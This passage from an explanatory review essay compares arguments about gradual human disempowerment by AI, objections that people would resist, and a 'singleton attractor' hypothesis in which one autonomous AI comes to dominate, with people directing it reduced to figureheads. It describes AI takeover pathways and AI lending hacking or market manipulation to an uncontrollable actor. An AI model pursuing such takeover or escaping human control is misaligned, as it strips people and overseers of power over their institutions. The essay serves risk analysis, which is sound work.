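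Removing breadth, by contrast, blocks the gradual pathway. If AI could do only a third of the tasks in the economy, many workers could move to the rest, as they have after earlier waves of automation, and employers would still need them. Removing adoption also blocks the pathway, because even a very capable system doesn't displace workers if nobody uses it.

Breadth and adoption may both be necessary, then, but this doesn't make them sufficient. The argument has at least two further conditions:

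- lasting loss of influence = AI can do most human work AND institutions adopt it widely AND nothing else keeps institutions answerable to people AND people fail to reverse course

The third condition could fail if ordinary people owned most of the AI companies, or if constitutions and courts protected them well enough. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would last. They mention an earlier argument about the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also point out that laws need someone to enforce them, and that a state with automated police would have less to fear from breaking them.

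These replies are plausible, but they rest on historical comparisons, and no society has yet automated most of its work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Researchers need many years of such measurements before they can say how much influence people lose for each job they lose.

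### Could people reverse course?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would presumably notice they were losing influence and try to stop it. He objects that the scenarios in Kasirzadeh and in Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, so society slides towards disaster with little opposition.

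Jedlička points to a long history of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He expects AI to displace many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also doubts that AI will spread evenly, because the US, the EU and China have very different laws and institutions.

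He uses *social singularity* to mean the point when people's reactions to expected advances in AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before anyone builds the AI they fear, so predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that resistance in one area comes under pressure from other areas, since companies can use their profits to influence politics and culture. A country that limited AI might also become poorer and militarily weaker than its rivals. Protest could become less effective if a government used AI to predict and suppress it.

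Jedlička's examples don't settle the question. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the danger is also hardest to see. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. Workers who judged their position by their pay might see no reason to resist until they had lost much of their bargaining power.

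Jedlička accepts that people could lose control permanently, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether people will act while they still have enough leverage. Neither paper estimates how likely that is.

### Would a capable agent have to finish the job?

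Gradual loss of control may also be only the first stage of a sudden loss. In a post from the research programme AI Safety Camp, O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues propose the "singleton attractor hypothesis", that all AI systems will eventually converge on a single set of goals. They think a world with several powerful AI systems is unstable. Rivals cooperate when each has something the others lack, but an AI that could keep improving could acquire any skill its rivals had and would no longer need them.

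They also expect a "takeover from within", in which the people directing a powerful AI become figureheads, like Aguirre's executive who only clicks "yes". If they are right, even a gradual pathway ends with one dominant, autonomous AI, so it would still require strong autonomy and generality in a single system.

O'Connell and colleagues also allow that a company or state using AI could become uncontrollable before the AI is fully agentic. Its people would supply the goals and the understanding of the world, and the AI would supply skills such as hacking or market manipulation. The rest of society could then lose control before the dominant AI appears. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that loss of control requires no deliberate action by AI at any stage, because people and institutions following their own incentives would be enough to cause it.

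The required attributes depend partly on what counts as the final step. Most people could permanently lose influence over the economy and government without an AI agent seizing anything. Extinction is harder to explain without a hostile agent. Rising prices for land and energy could in principle leave people unable to survive, but a society with that much wealth could support them at little cost, so there would have to be some reason it didn't, such as a hostile agent or indifferent institutions.

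The attractor hypothesis is uncertain. O'Connell and colleagues call their map of pathways preliminary, and their argument depends on AI being able to keep improving without any effective limit. Control of chip factories, energy or territory could give several rivals lasting advantages even if one of them had a more intelligent system.

### What one scenario per risk can show

Chin acknowledges that he models only one scenario for each risk. A superintelligent system that took over by persuading officials would need different access from one that built drones, so someone who read only the drone scenario might guard the wrong things. He also analyses each risk separately, although he expects them to interact.

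His pathways have no probabilities either, so they can't show which of the two is more likely or how much a safeguard would reduce the risk. Estimating the probability of the gradual pathway would be especially difficult because its steps feed back into one another. Multiplying a chain of probabilities, as Carlsmith does for a takeover, would leave out how companies' wealth changes politics and politics then changes what companies are allowed to do.

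Chin's partly subjective choice of hazard also affects which attributes look necessary. He focuses on capabilities, which matches the tests developers already run, so generality comes at the start of the gradual chain and is necessary by construction. But for geopolitical risk, the hazard he chooses is a destabilised international environment, which isn't a property of AI.

He could have treated gradual loss of control the same way and started from competition between companies and states. AI's general capabilities would then be one source of risk among several, and an analyst would first look for ways a company or country could keep people in charge without falling behind competitors.
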